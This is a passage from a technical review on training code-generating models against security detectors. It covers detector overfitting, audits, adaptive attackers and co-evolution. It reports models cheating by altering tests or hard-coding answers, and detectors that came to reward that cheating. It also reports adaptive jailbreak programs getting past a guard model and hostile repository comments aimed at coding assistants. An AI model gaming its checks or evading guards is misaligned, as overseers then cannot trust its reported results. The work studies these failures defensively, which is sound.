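A vulnerable function and its patched version may differ by a single line, so such pairs are a demanding test for learned detectors. PrimeVul, a 2024 dataset, introduced this kind of paired evaluation. According to Liu and Gao's summary of its results in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), language models, including large general-purpose ones, rarely judged both versions of a function correctly.

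Liu and Gao got a similar result in a small experiment. Deepseek-chat classified both versions correctly in 10 of 30 PrimeVul pairs, while random guessing would get seven or eight. Giving it facts from a static analyzer raised the count to 11. Presenting those facts as a checklist lowered it to five or six, because the model labeled more functions safe after working through the list.

*Beyond True or False* (2026) examined the reasons ten models gave for their verdicts. Fewer than 30% of responses gave correct reasoning about both the vulnerable version and the patched one. The models' verdicts were right considerably more often than their explanations, so a detector's accuracy can overstate how well it recognises the flaw.

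If a judge gives the flawed and fixed versions of the code the same verdict, training doesn't reward the fix. The judges in these experiments were mostly prompted general-purpose models. A detector trained specifically to find vulnerabilities, such as the one Wu and colleagues built for SecCoderX, may do better.

A judge given an analyzer's output can also repeat the analyzer's mistakes. In their main experiment, with eleven model configurations, Liu and Gao inserted false notes that a missing safety check was present. These lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 points compared with true notes about the same operations. False notes that a present check was missing did much less harm, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

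### Using one tool for training and evaluation

CodeQL is still a common way to measure code security. *The Language of Security* (2026), a study of how prompt wording affects generated code, labels a program vulnerable if CodeQL's default queries report at least one weakness. This can be a reasonable way to compare models if CodeQL's misses affect them about equally. It works badly for a generator trained on CodeQL's results, as already seen with REAL.

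CodeQL flagged two of the 42 programs in Dai and colleagues' sample, giving a score of 95%. If training eliminated exactly those two programs, the score would rise to 100%, even though 19 of the remaining 40 would be vulnerable.

PromSec has a similar setup, although it changes prompts rather than the generator's weights. It uses Bandit to decide when Python code is clean, and Tessa and colleagues report that its original evaluation also used Bandit. Dai and colleagues checked its output with other analyzers. For DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral on SecCodePLT+, PromSec's code scored as more secure than the original model's under Bandit but less secure under Bearer.

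PromSec may have steered the models towards flaws that Bandit misses, but the evidence is weak because Bearer raises false alarms and the pattern doesn't hold in every case. For GPT-4o on BigCodeBench, PromSec raised Bearer's score from 64% to 69% and left Bandit's almost unchanged.

Adding a second analyzer doesn't solve the empty-program problem. In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-Coder wrote a working program that created files at a user-supplied path without checking where the path led. With CodeGuard+, the model wrote only the imports and the function's opening line for the same task.

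On BigCodeBench, PromSec turned 43% of DeepSeek-Coder's working but insecure programs into programs that passed the analyzers but no longer worked. Dai and colleagues read these programs and found that 92% had lost the code related to the vulnerability. With GPT-3.5, PromSec raised Bandit's score from 75% to 85%, but the share of programs passing all their unit tests fell from 51% to 32%. The functional-and-secure rate, which counts only programs that pass the unit tests and all three analyzers, fell from 32% to 24%.

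## Have trained models been seen to overfit their detector?

Trained models have overfit their detector in a few experiments, where the detector's score kept rising while results on hidden tests stopped improving or got worse. In others, a generator trained against a fixed detector wrote safer code, as measured by tests not used in its training. Le and colleagues made the most direct comparison, between their own FALCON system and rival detectors, first while a model revised its code and then in reinforcement learning.

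### Five rounds of repair

In the first experiment, GPT-5.4-mini wrote programs for the 119 tasks of CWEval and revised them for up to five rounds, using feedback from one detector in each run. The four detectors were CodeQL; a language-model judge that read the source code; security tests that a language model wrote along with their expected results; and FALCON, which attacks the running program and checks what happens. The model's weights never changed, so this was not training, but like training, repeated revision favours code that the detector passes. CWEval's own functional and security tests, which none of the detectors could use, served as the held-out check.

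| Source of feedback | Gain according to the detector (points) | Gain in functional-and-secure rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | +16.0 | 0 |
| Model-written tests | +11.8 | −1.7 |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |

The detector's figure includes every program it marks as secure, while the held-out figure includes only secure programs that also work, so the two need not match exactly.

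The gain from CodeQL was small, but it transferred. Six more programs passed CodeQL, and eight more tasks ended with a working, secure program. In a separate check on this benchmark, using programs written by three other GPT models, CodeQL caught only 34% of the insecure cases and wrongly flagged 18% of the secure ones. Low recall may still do little harm in a repair loop, because each alert describes a specific flaw that the model can fix, and a missed flaw stays as it was.

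The judge's zero is a net figure, since by the fifth round the model had gained six Python tasks and lost four in C++ and two in Go. Le and colleagues consider the gap between 16 points and zero consistent with overoptimisation, but false alarms could also explain it, because a model that tries to repair a nonexistent flaw can break working code. In the same separate check, language models that judged source code flagged 37% to 51% of the secure cases. The paper gives only the combined rate for these runs, so it is unclear whether the lost tasks failed on function or on security.

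The 1.7-point drop with model-written tests amounts to two tasks, which could be chance. The more important result is that 14 more programs passed those tests without any gain on the hidden ones.

### Six rewards on the same tasks

Le and colleagues then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Half of the reward was the unit-test pass rate and half was a security score, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula from the first section. The security score came from REAL's static analyzer, SecCodePRM, FALCON, or the average of two of these. SecCodePRM is a process reward model, a learned model that scores the intermediate steps of an answer, here for security.

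Training made 50 passes over 655 tasks, sampling eight programs per task on each pass, so the generator attempted every task about 400 times. The KL weight was only 0.001, which did little to keep the generator near its starting point. Each setup ran with three random seeds. The table gives the functional-and-secure rate on 164 new tasks, measured with unit and security tests that were not used in any reward.

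| Security reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.3% | 70.9% |

The generator's training reward rose steadily in all six setups. At 3 billion parameters, when REAL or SecCodePRM was the only reward, the held-out rate eventually declined while the training reward kept climbing. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with reward models. At 7 billion parameters, the two rewards also transferred worse than FALCON, but the decline was less clear. Le and colleagues show the training rewards only as curves and give no score for the untrained models, so the size of the fall is hard to judge.

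Memorisation may also contribute to the gap. The training reward comes from tasks that the generator has attempted hundreds of times, and the held-out rate comes from new ones. Some of the difference may therefore be ordinary overfitting to the training tasks, which would occur even with a perfect detector. Memorisation cannot easily explain why FALCON did better, since all the setups used the same tasks and number of passes. Running each detector on the held-out programs would separate the two causes. If REAL's analyzer passed those programs while the security tests failed them, the generator would have overfitted to the analyzer.

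The experiment also has no run with unit tests as the only reward, so it does not show what each security score added. Some indirect evidence suggests that the generator trained with REAL still improved. Yao and colleagues found that the original 7-billion-parameter model passed the unit tests on 30% of the benchmark's 164 test tasks, so its functional-and-secure rate was at most 30%. If Le and colleagues started from the same model and used the same unit tests, training with REAL raised that rate by at least 27 points, to 57%. Much of the gain probably came from the unit-test half of the reward, but the additional programs also passed independent security tests.

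FALCON was also a fixed detector in this experiment. A language model wrote a set of attacks for each task after reading the untrained generator's solutions, and these attacks stayed the same throughout training to save computing time. Le and colleagues acknowledge that this may encourage the generator to specialise in resisting these attacks. Because the experiment compared only fixed detectors, it does not show whether updating a detector helps.

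The held-out check may also favour FALCON, because both the check and FALCON run the program on hostile inputs. REAL's analyzer can penalise an actual flaw that the benchmark's tests never trigger, so removing that flaw doesn't raise the generator's score on those tests. But FALCON led REAL by more than 10 points at both sizes, and the check had no connection to the attacks used in training.

Adding REAL's analyzer to FALCON raised the 3-billion-parameter model from 49% to 57%, and adding SecCodePRM to FALCON raised the larger model from 69% to 77%. Evidently, a detector that gives a poor reward alone can still supply information that another detector lacks. Averaging REAL with SecCodePRM, however, did no better than REAL alone.

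### A detector that lost track of cheating

A clearer case of a detector failing during training comes from work on cheating rather than vulnerabilities. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained Qwen3-8B on programming-competition problems that the model could pass by altering the tests or hard-coding the expected answers. The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus λ times a detector's suspicion score between 0 and 1. Without this penalty, a GPT-5.4 judge classified 82% to 91% of the passing solutions on held-out problems as cheats.

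Jiang and colleagues measured their detectors by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen cheating solution gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and a random one has 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector usually gives the honest solution the higher score.

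One of the penalties used a fixed text classifier, which scores a program by its words and word pairs. With λ = 10, its AUC on the generator's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240, and cheating returned to 46% of passing solutions in training. Of 344 cheating solutions, 339 scored below 0.5, which gives an on-policy recall of 1.5% if 0.5 is the threshold for a flag. The cheats were still detectable, since another detector, which uses the model's internal states and was not part of that run's reward, flagged 96% of them.

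With an AUC of 0.14, the cheating solution received a smaller penalty than an honest one in about 86% of comparisons, so the penalty encouraged cheating. This is worse than a yes-or-no detector missing a flaw, because that detector would treat the flawed program and a secure one alike, while a graded score can rank the flawed program as safer.

A fixed detector does not always fail this way. Jiang and colleagues also trained against a classifier that uses 22 features of the finished files, such as changes to test cases and copied input or output values. After the same 240 steps, its AUC was 0.98 and the cheating rate was 1.2%. The two classifiers had performed much more similarly in ordinary testing on a fixed set of solutions, where the AUC, averaged over problems, was 0.953 for the text classifier and 0.985 for the feature classifier. High accuracy before training was therefore a poor guide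 to which classifier would still detect cheating after training.

Cheating can also persist when the detector works, if the penalty is too small. A cheat that passes the tests earns a reward of 1, minus the penalty weight λ times its suspicion score, while an honest attempt that fails earns about 0. At λ = 0.5, even a cheat with the highest possible suspicion score earns 0.5, which is still more than an honest failure earns. With one of the detectors that read internal states, cheats made up 81% of passing solutions at this weight, almost the same as without a penalty. Their share fell to 30% at λ = 1 and to between 1% and 5% at λ = 2 and λ = 10.

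At λ = 1, a cheat with the maximum score earns as much as an honest failure. With the internal-state detector, longer training at this weight eliminated cheating. With another detector, which reads the model's states after it is asked whether it answered truthfully, 51% of passing solutions were still cheats. A developer cannot tell a failing detector from a weak penalty by the cheating rate alone, and also has to measure the detector's accuracy on current outputs.

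The pressure on these detectors was probably much stronger than in most security training. Cheating earned the full reward on problems that the model often couldn't solve honestly. Vulnerable code usually has a much smaller advantage, as the factor of about 1.2 from Yao and colleagues' results suggests. The experiments trained only one model, for at most 360 steps.

### SecCoderX and independent gains

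Wu and colleagues provide evidence that a generator can improve by training against a fixed learned detector. For SecCoderX, they trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on public collections of vulnerable and repaired code, with explanations written by GPT-4.1 for part of the data. They also generated about 24,000 coding prompts, each designed to elicit one of 24 weaknesses. During the generator's training, the reward model receives each program with the name of the weakness its prompt targets, so it only has to check for that one.

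These prompts have no unit tests, so the reward compares each program with the one the untrained generator wrote for the same prompt:

R = r_fmt + r_vul + r_len + r_vul·r_len·(1 + r_ast)

The format reward, r_fmt, is 1 for a correctly formatted answer. The vulnerability reward, r_vul, is 2 if the reward model finds no flaw and 0 if it does. The length reward, r_len, is 1 for a program between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, −0.5 for one between 30% and 50% shorter, and −2 for any other length. The syntax-tree reward, r_ast, measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how much of the original's syntax tree the new program retains.

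The last term of the formula pays for a clean verdict only when the program's length is reasonable. These values follow from the formula for correctly formatted answers:

| Program | Passes the reward model | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Normal length, same structure | 8 | 2 |
| Normal length, half the structure retained | 7 | 2 |
| 40% shorter, half the structure retained | 1 | 0.5 |
| Empty | −3 | −1 |

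Although an empty program contains no vulnerability, it earns less than a flagged program of normal length. Cutting 40% of the code to get a clean verdict isn't worthwhile either. But these guards also strengthen the reward for a missed flaw. The prompts encourage vulnerable code, so the original program often contains the weakness. If the reward model misses it, repeating the original earns the maximum of 8, and a real fix can't earn more.

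The reward model makes many errors on some data. On PrimeVul, the dataset of real vulnerable functions and their patched versions discussed in the previous section, its precision was 50% and its recall 81%. Its false-positive rate also depends on the share of vulnerable programs in the test set. An even split would suit such a dataset, but the paper's summary of the test sets gives only total counts.

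If half the programs were vulnerable, the reward model would catch about 40 of the 50 vulnerable programs in every 100. At a precision of 50%, it would also flag about 40 of the 50 secure ones, a false-positive rate of 80%. It would then pass about 20% of each group, so a pass would be almost no evidence that a program is secure.

The reward model did better on R2Vul, another collection of real code, with 73% precision and 71% recall. If half the samples were vulnerable, these figures would imply a false-positive rate of 27%, and the limit from the second section would be 2.5, compared with 1.05 on PrimeVul. The generator's own programs may also be easier to judge than PrimeVul's patched functions.

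Training did improve the results. Wu and colleagues report an effective safety rate, which gives each secure program its functionality score and each insecure program zero, then averages over all tasks. They tested three generators on two benchmarks:

| Generator | CyberSecEval | CWEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 21.0 → 25.8 | 19.0 → 18.1 | 20.0 → 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 26.5 → 29.5 | 30.4 → 34.3 | 28.4 → 31.9 |
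| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.0 → 37.3 | 32.9 → 34.3 | 32.5 → 35.8 |

The paper's headline gain of about 10% is relative to the untrained models. In absolute terms, the averages rose by 2.0 to 3.5 points.

Wu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without the vulnerability reward. On average, about 48% of its programs were then secure, almost the same as before training. With the reward, 54% were secure. This comparison shows that the detector's verdicts caused the improvement in security. Le and colleagues' experiment could not establish this for their rewards.

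The study didn't use the reward model to evaluate the test programs, so the evaluation was independent in that sense. CWEval runs each program, while CyberSecEval uses a rule-based detector, and in this study Gemini-2.5-Flash scored whether the code worked for CyberSecEval. CWEval is more independent because CyberSecEval's detector and the reward model both analyze source code and may miss some of the same flaws.

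On CWEval, the number of secure programs out of 119 tasks rose from 28 to 29 for CodeLlama, from 39 to 50 for the smaller Qwen model, and from 40 to 46 for the larger one. Each generator wrote only one program per task, so only the change from 39 to 50 is large enough to be fairly convincing. The results support a modest improvement in security, but they do not measure overfitting. Measuring it would require comparing the benchmark results with the reward model's own pass rate on these tasks before and after training.

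Source-code checks can also mislead when models are trained by other methods. Wu and colleagues applied SafeCoder, the fine-tuning method from the previous section, to the larger Qwen model. The share of secure programs rose from 62% to 68% on CyberSecEval but fell from 34% to 19% on CWEval. The functionality score on CWEval also fell, from 60% to 41%, so broken code may explain much of the drop in secure programs.

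*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* reports a milder version of this split after reinforcement learning. Ordinary PPO raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's security rate on CodeLMSec, another benchmark, from 76% to 85%, and its CyberSecEval pass rate from 62% to 66%. The model's functional-and-secure rate on CWEval hardly changed, moving from 29% to 27% in C and C++ and from 45% to 46% in Python.

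The paper's own method, SRCode, improved the CWEval results to 38% in C and C++ and 54% in Python. It first fine-tunes the generator on finding and repairing vulnerabilities, then uses a teacher model to reward secure tokens and penalise vulnerable programs. Fine-tuning on the paper's dataset without reinforcement learning gave 33% and 48%, so the gain didn't come only from the new examples. As with SecCoderX, training with a learned judge of source code improved the generator's results on tests that ran its programs.

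### Checking a generator during training

To find overfitting, a developer has to compare the detector's results with an independent measure on the same programs. Most of the work is in auditing a random sample of programs that the detector passed, for example with attacks that played no part in training or with careful human review. Auditing the flagged programs as well gives the detector's precision. The two audits together give an estimate of on-policy recall:

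recall = f·p / (f·p + (1 − f)·m)

Here f is the share of all programs that the detector flags, p is its precision, and m is the share of unflagged programs that the audit finds vulnerable. In the second section's worked example, after training with only the penalty, f is 0.6%, p is 84% and m is 13%. The formula then gives an on-policy recall of about 4%, which matches the figure in that example.

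Low on-policy recall shows that the detector can no longer measure how much vulnerable code remains. It doesn't prove that training has failed, since vulnerable code became much rarer in that example. Whether security has improved depends on the total share of vulnerable code, f·p + (1 − f)·m.

An audit of 300 unflagged programs is enough to find a problem of this size, since it would find about 39 vulnerable programs if the rate were 13%. If it found none, the true rate would probably be below 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of drawing 300 secure programs in a row is 0.99^300, about 5%. More generally, when an audit of n programs finds no vulnerable ones, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n, so lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 programs.

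The audit should start before training, because a single result is hard to interpret. In the worked example, 300 unflagged programs would include about 39 vulnerable ones before training. Training with only the penalty would leave that number about the same, because the penalty acts only on flagged programs. When vulnerable code also earns more functional reward, the number rises to about 128. Such an increase shows that training is favouring vulnerable programs that the detector misses.

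These limits assume that the audit catches every flaw. If it catches only a share s of them, the upper limit becomes about 3/(n·s). With CodeQL's recall of 34% in Le and colleagues' check, no findings in 300 programs would put the limit near 3%, not 1%. This also assumes that CodeQL finds flaws the training detector misses as often as it finds others. If both tools miss the same flaws, a clean audit is weak evidence that the programs are secure.

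The sample should cover many tasks, since a generator tends to repeat a flaw when given the same prompt. Ten programs from each of 30 tasks give much less information than one program from each of 300. The tasks should also be new to the generator, to separate detector overfitting from memorisation.

A single audit at the end of training can miss an earlier peak in security, such as the one in Le and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter runs. Auditing several checkpoints lets the developer choose an earlier version of the generator. A second automatic detector can run more often than the audit, as long as it isn't used in the reward. Choosing the checkpoint with the best score favours one that did well partly by luck, so the final security estimate needs a fresh sample.

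## Why does a fixed detector say little about an adaptive attacker?

An audit estimates how much vulnerable code a generator writes for a chosen set of prompts. An adaptive attacker studies a defence before choosing an attack, and can use prompts outside that set. Security against such an attacker depends on the attack that works best, which training may never have included.

### The worst case over attacks

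Let L(π, a) be the expected loss when someone uses attack a on generator π, for example the share of attempts that cause harm. Let A_B be the set of attacks that the attacker can carry out with budget B, which may limit queries, computing time or access. The worst-case loss is

W_B(π) = max L(π, a), taken over all a in A_B

Training lowers the loss for one attack, a0, which may just be the ordinary prompts in the training set. Because a0 is one of the attacks in A_B, L(π, a0) is a lower bound on the worst-case loss W_B(π), but not an upper bound. An upper bound requires extra knowledge, such as a guarantee that no other attack in A_B raises the loss more than ε above L(π, a0), and training against a0 doesn't provide that.

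A fixed detector introduces a second gap because it understates even L(π, a0) when it misses vulnerabilities. A perfect detector would close that gap but would still provide no information about attacks other than a0.

These invented losses show how the two measures can disagree:

| Generator | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
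| Trained against attack 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Trained against all three | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Training against attack 1 cuts the loss from that attack by seven eighths and lowers the average loss. If the attacker can carry out only attacks 1 and 2, the worst case falls from 0.50 to 0.30. If the attacker can also carry out attack 3, the worst case is 0.55, slightly higher than before training. The third generator does worse than the second on attack 1, so a developer who tested only that attack would wrongly choose the second.

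### What the attacker can target

An attacker may target the generator's input, the finished program, or the reviewer who decides whether to accept the code. A security penalty affects these three targets very differently.

The model's input includes the user's request and any other text it reads, so the attacker may be the user or someone who leaves a misleading comment in a shared repository that a coding assistant will later read. A security penalty helps against these attackers only if training includes hostile inputs. Liu and colleagues included many when they trained PurpCode. They started from about 92,000 code snippets and kept the 7,288 in which an analyzer, mainly CodeGuru, confirmed a vulnerability. A language model then wrote requests that would lead to similar code. Some requests described only what the code should do, while others explicitly asked for the insecure method.

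The hostile prompts therefore came mostly from flaws that CodeGuru recognises, and the security reward depended on the same tool. A flaw that its rules didn't cover was less likely to appear in a training prompt, and the generator wasn't penalised for writing it.

Liu and colleagues' team won the defending side of a competition that involved adaptive attackers. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournaments, in which five university teams built automated attackers and five built coding assistants. Each attacker had 200 scored conversations with each assistant, with up to five prompts per conversation. From the second tournament on, attackers first had 200 unscored conversations with each assistant to look for weaknesses. They could then adapt automatically, but the teams couldn't retrain or adjust their systems by hand before the scored round. Assistants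 lost points if they became less useful, so they couldn't win by refusing everything.

This is much closer to an adaptive test than a fixed benchmark, but its scores don't measure the worst case, because the organisers ranked assistants by their average success against the five attackers. They also used CodeGuru to identify vulnerable code, counting flaws of medium severity or above, the same threshold that Liu and colleagues used in training. If CodeGuru missed a flaw and the request wasn't malicious, the assistant got credit for a successful defence, so the win is weak evidence about CodeGuru's blind spots. The win also isn't a direct test of the published 32-billion-parameter PurpCode model, because the rules required assistants to use an 8-billion-parameter model from Amazon.

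The second target is the running program, which an attacker can probe without interacting with the generator. A security penalty addresses this target most directly, since each flaw it removes is one fewer to exploit, but the attacker needs only one flaw. In the second section's worked example, the penalty alone lowered the share of vulnerable programs from 40% to 13%. Suppose an application contains 20 generated functions, each independently vulnerable at those rates. The expected number of vulnerable functions falls from 8 to 2.6, but the chance of at least one falls only from nearly 100% to 94%. Even if just 1% of functions were vulnerable, the chance would be 18%.

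The reduction still matters, because the attacker has to find the remaining flaws. Many attackers have little time or skill and rely on common scanning tools. Code from a generator trained against a similar tool may well resist them, because training removed the flaws they look for. A determined attacker will look for other flaws. Amazon's *Call for Proposals* for the challenge's second year moves the competition towards resistance to such attackers, ranking assistants partly by how well the applications built with them withstand attack.

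The third target is the reviewer, which may be a person, a scanner or another model that checks submitted code. An attacker can write the code by hand or with any model, so penalizing one generator doesn't stop them, and defending against them means improving the reviewer. One such attacker is the Red model in *Peer Pressure*, which learns to write vulnerable code that a defender accepts.

### Three secure-coding methods under a joint test

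*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) tested how changes to the prompt or its comments affect SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec, three of the methods that Dai and colleagues compared. None of the three trains the generator by reinforcement learning, so the results apply to such training only by analogy. PromSec is the closest match because it optimises against a fixed detector.

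Tessa and colleagues first used each method's original security measure. In one condition, a language model reversed the security advice in comments, such as by changing "validate inputs" to "disable input validation". SVEN's security rate fell by 13 points from 93.7%, and SafeCoder's fell from 89.0% to 80.6%. PromSec's rate rose under every change, from 88% to between 90% and 98%. They suggest that difficult inputs trigger more rounds of repair, but they also warn that Bandit both guided the repairs and scored the results.

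They then evaluated all three methods with a joint test based on CodeSecEval, a set of 180 Python tasks with functional and security tests. To pass, a program had to satisfy CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o as a judge, and CodeSecEval's tests. The percentages below count missing outputs as failures.

| | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure according to CodeQL | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Secure according to Bandit | 61.2% | 54.6% | 80.7% |
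| Secure according to GPT-4o | 7.0% | 10.1% | 20.6% |
| Secure and functional according to the tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Joint result, original prompts | 7.0% | 10.2% | 15.5% |
| Joint result, reversed security advice | 9.3% | 9.4% | 17.6% |
| Joint result, student-style questions | 3.4% | 4.3% | 15.2% |

Tessa and colleagues say SafeCoder falls from 54.6% secure under CodeQL to 10.2% secure and functional. Their results table lists 54.6% for Bandit and 64.8% for CodeQL, but the drop is large from either figure.

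A more serious problem is that the joint rate is higher than the test rate for all three methods. This should be impossible, because a program that passes all four checks must pass the tests, and the paper doesn't explain it. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the joint rate also matches GPT-4o's rate to within 0.1 points under all three kinds of prompt. The calculation may have left out the tests. If the test figures are correct, the true joint rates on the original prompts are at most 5.8%, 3.0% and 13.3%.

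These low rates reflect failures to produce working code as well as missed vulnerabilities. Between 37% and 60% of the expected programs didn't work, and SVEN and SafeCoder produced nothing in more than a fifth of cases. The underlying models were also weak. Without SVEN, the largest of its CodeGen models solved only 18.6% of the problems on HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, at the first attempt. The joint test has no results for the unmodified models, so it can't show how much of the failure came from the security methods.

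Most of the gap between the analyzers' figures and the often-quoted range of 3% to 17% under changed prompts already existed on the original prompts, once programs also had to work and pass GPT-4o's check. Changing the prompts moved the joint rate by between −5.9 and +2.3 points. The largest drop was SafeCoder's on student-style questions, where it produced output in only 45.7% of cases, down from 73.4%. If its success rate per program had stayed the same, the missing outputs would explain about two thirds of the drop in its joint rate.

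The student-style questions also changed more than the tone, because GPT-4o was instructed to write a natural request that could plausibly lead a model to produce vulnerable code. On these questions, CodeQL rated 99.6% of PromSec's programs secure, but 76% of them didn't work, which a developer who checked only CodeQL's score would have missed.

GPT-4o wrote all these changes in advance, and no attacker learned from the models' answers. The audit measures L(π, a) for a few fixed attacks. An attacker who searched for the best prompt could do better than any of them.

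### Fresh attackers against frozen detectors

A re-attack test comes closer to the worst case. Researchers freeze a defence, train a new attacker against it, and measure how often that attacker succeeds. The clearest example comes from research on information operations, in which states run networks of social-media accounts that hide their origin. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained detectors that read an account's posts one at a time and decide whether to flag the account, pass it or wait for more posts. Their simulated attackers chose the emotion, type and timing of each post.

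New attackers were trained to evade each of four frozen detectors over 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, with five random seeds. The attackers had three starting points: copying the behaviour of real campaign accounts, prior training to attract engagement, and prior training to evade a different detector. Each cell in the table gives the miss rate (the share of attacking accounts that the detector passed), first for the earlier attacker and then for the new one.

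| How the detector was trained | Copied behaviour | Engagement practice | Evasion practice | Worst case after re-attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On 12 archived campaigns | 0.41 → 0.78 | 0.28 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Co-evolution with one agent type | 0.33 → 0.64 | 0.24 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.31 | 0.64 |
| On a population in random order | 0.22 → 0.37 | 0.17 → 0.26 | 0.21 → 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Full method, easiest agents first | 0.15 → 0.23 | 0.12 → 0.18 | 0.16 → 0.22 | 0.23 |

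The first and last detectors performed almost equally well in ordinary testing, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.90 and 0.91 on accounts from the training campaigns. After re-attack, the first missed 81% of attacking accounts in its worst case, and the last missed 23%. The full method's false-alarm rate was 10%, compared with 12% for the detector trained on archived campaigns, so its lower miss rate didn't come from flagging more innocent accounts.

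The second row shows the danger of testing a detector only against the attacker used in training. That detector had trained with agents that had practised evasion, and at first it missed only 19% of them. A new attacker with the same starting point raised the miss rate to 31%, and one that started from copied behaviour raised it to 64%. The detector had learned to catch one kind of attacker better than others.

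The attackers' budget limits what these results can show. New attackers passed a 50% miss rate against the detector trained on archived campaigns within 14 to 41 rounds on average, depending on their starting point. None reached 50% against the full method, but its miss rates had risen by 6 to 8 points by the time Tian and Rizoiu stopped at 100 rounds. The attackers also had far fewer choices than someone writing code, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to code detectors.

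*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that average attack success against hardened Android malware detectors rose from 8.7% when attacker and defender had the same set of possible changes to 91.3% when the attacker had twice as many.

In chat safety, *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed and adaptive attacks against a fixed guard model, Llama Guard 3, protecting DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Prompts written in advance succeeded 8.16% of the time, while two programs that revised their prompts after seeing the responses succeeded 39.9% and 97.9% of the time.

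Adaptation doesn't explain the whole difference, because the two adaptive programs were also stronger without the guard. They succeeded 50% and 98% of the time without it, compared with about 26% for the prepared prompts. The guard cut the success rate by about two thirds for the prepared prompts, by a fifth for one adaptive program, and hardly at all for the other. The result also depended on the protected model. With Kimi K3, the same guard nearly halved the first adaptive program's success rate, from 28% to 16%.

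### A re-attack test for code generators

The worst-case formula and these experiments suggest how to test a generator trained with a security penalty. The developer first freezes the whole system, including any filter that checks the output, so that every attack faces the same defence. The developer then trains a new attacker against this frozen system. Reusing the attacker or prompts from training would mostly measure L(π, a0) again.

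A single attacker may get stuck on a weak strategy, so the test needs several starting points and random seeds. It should also include the generator from before security training as a comparison. If the attackers also fail against this earlier version, the search was probably too weak to provide much evidence about the trained one.

Each defence should face attackers with the same budget, including the number of queries, amount of training and available information. Otherwise, a defence can look stronger because its attackers had a smaller budget. Reporting attack success at several budgets helps, since a generator that resists ten queries may fail after a thousand. The developer also has to check whether the defence reduces functionality or causes needless refusals on ordinary tasks.

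What counts as a successful attack depends on the target. An attack on the input succeeds if the generated program works but fails a held-out check. An attack on a running program succeeds if the attacker demonstrates an exploit. An attack on a reviewer succeeds if the frozen reviewer accepts code with a demonstrated flaw.

The main result should be the highest success rate across attackers, reported alongside the average. But picking the highest of several noisy results exaggerates the success rate. If five attackers each have a true success rate of 20% and are tested on 100 independent tasks, the best of the five will score about 25% on average. The developer can correct for this by running the winning attacker again on new tasks. The corrected figure is still only a lower bound on W_B(π), because the attackers may all have missed a better attack within the same budget.

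## Does it help to train the detector together with its opponent?

Co-evolution makes re-attacks like those in the previous section part of training. An attacker learns to beat the current detector, the detector learns from the attacker's latest programs, and the cycle repeats. In the main experiment on code, the resulting detector did moderately better on applications it had never seen, but the experiment did not produce a more secure generator. The related experiments that did train a code writer either kept their security detector fixed or dealt with ordinary bugs.

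### Best responses and cycles

In game theory, this kind of training is a game between two players, the attacker and the detector. The attacker's strategy is a way of writing vulnerable code, and the detector's strategy is a way of deciding what to flag. A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given opposing strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing alone. An equilibrium strategy may be a random mix of several simpler ones.

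Equilibrium matters because in a zero-sum game, where one player gains exactly what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy minimizes the detector's worst-case loss. This guarantee covers only the attacks that the game allows.

Training the attacker and the detector in turns doesn't always lead to an equilibrium. Suppose they play rock-paper-scissors and take turns switching to their best response. The attacker starts with rock.

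| Update | Who switches | Attacker plays | Detector plays | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detector | rock | paper | Detector |
| 2 | Attacker | scissors | paper | Attacker |
| 3 | Detector | scissors | rock | Detector |
| 4 | Attacker | paper | rock | Attacker |
| 5 | Detector | paper | scissors | Detector |
| 6 | Attacker | rock | scissors | Attacker |
| 7 | Detector | rock | paper | Detector |

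Every update beats the current opponent, but the seventh puts the players back where they were after the first. A developer who looked only at the result after each update would see a win every time. In equilibrium, each player picks each move a third of the time, and no opponent can do better than break even on average.

A detector could cycle in the same way if learning to catch one kind of flaw made it forget another. Real detectors can also improve by learning to catch new flaws while still catching the old ones. Training may combine progress with cycling, and the two can't be told apart from the reward alone.

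### Populations of opponents

The players in the table cycle because each responds only to the latest opponent. Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead keeps every strategy found in training. It plays the stored strategies against each other and uses the results to choose a mix for each player, for example the equilibrium among the stored strategies. It then trains a new best response for each player to the opponent's mix, adds it to the stored strategies and repeats the process.

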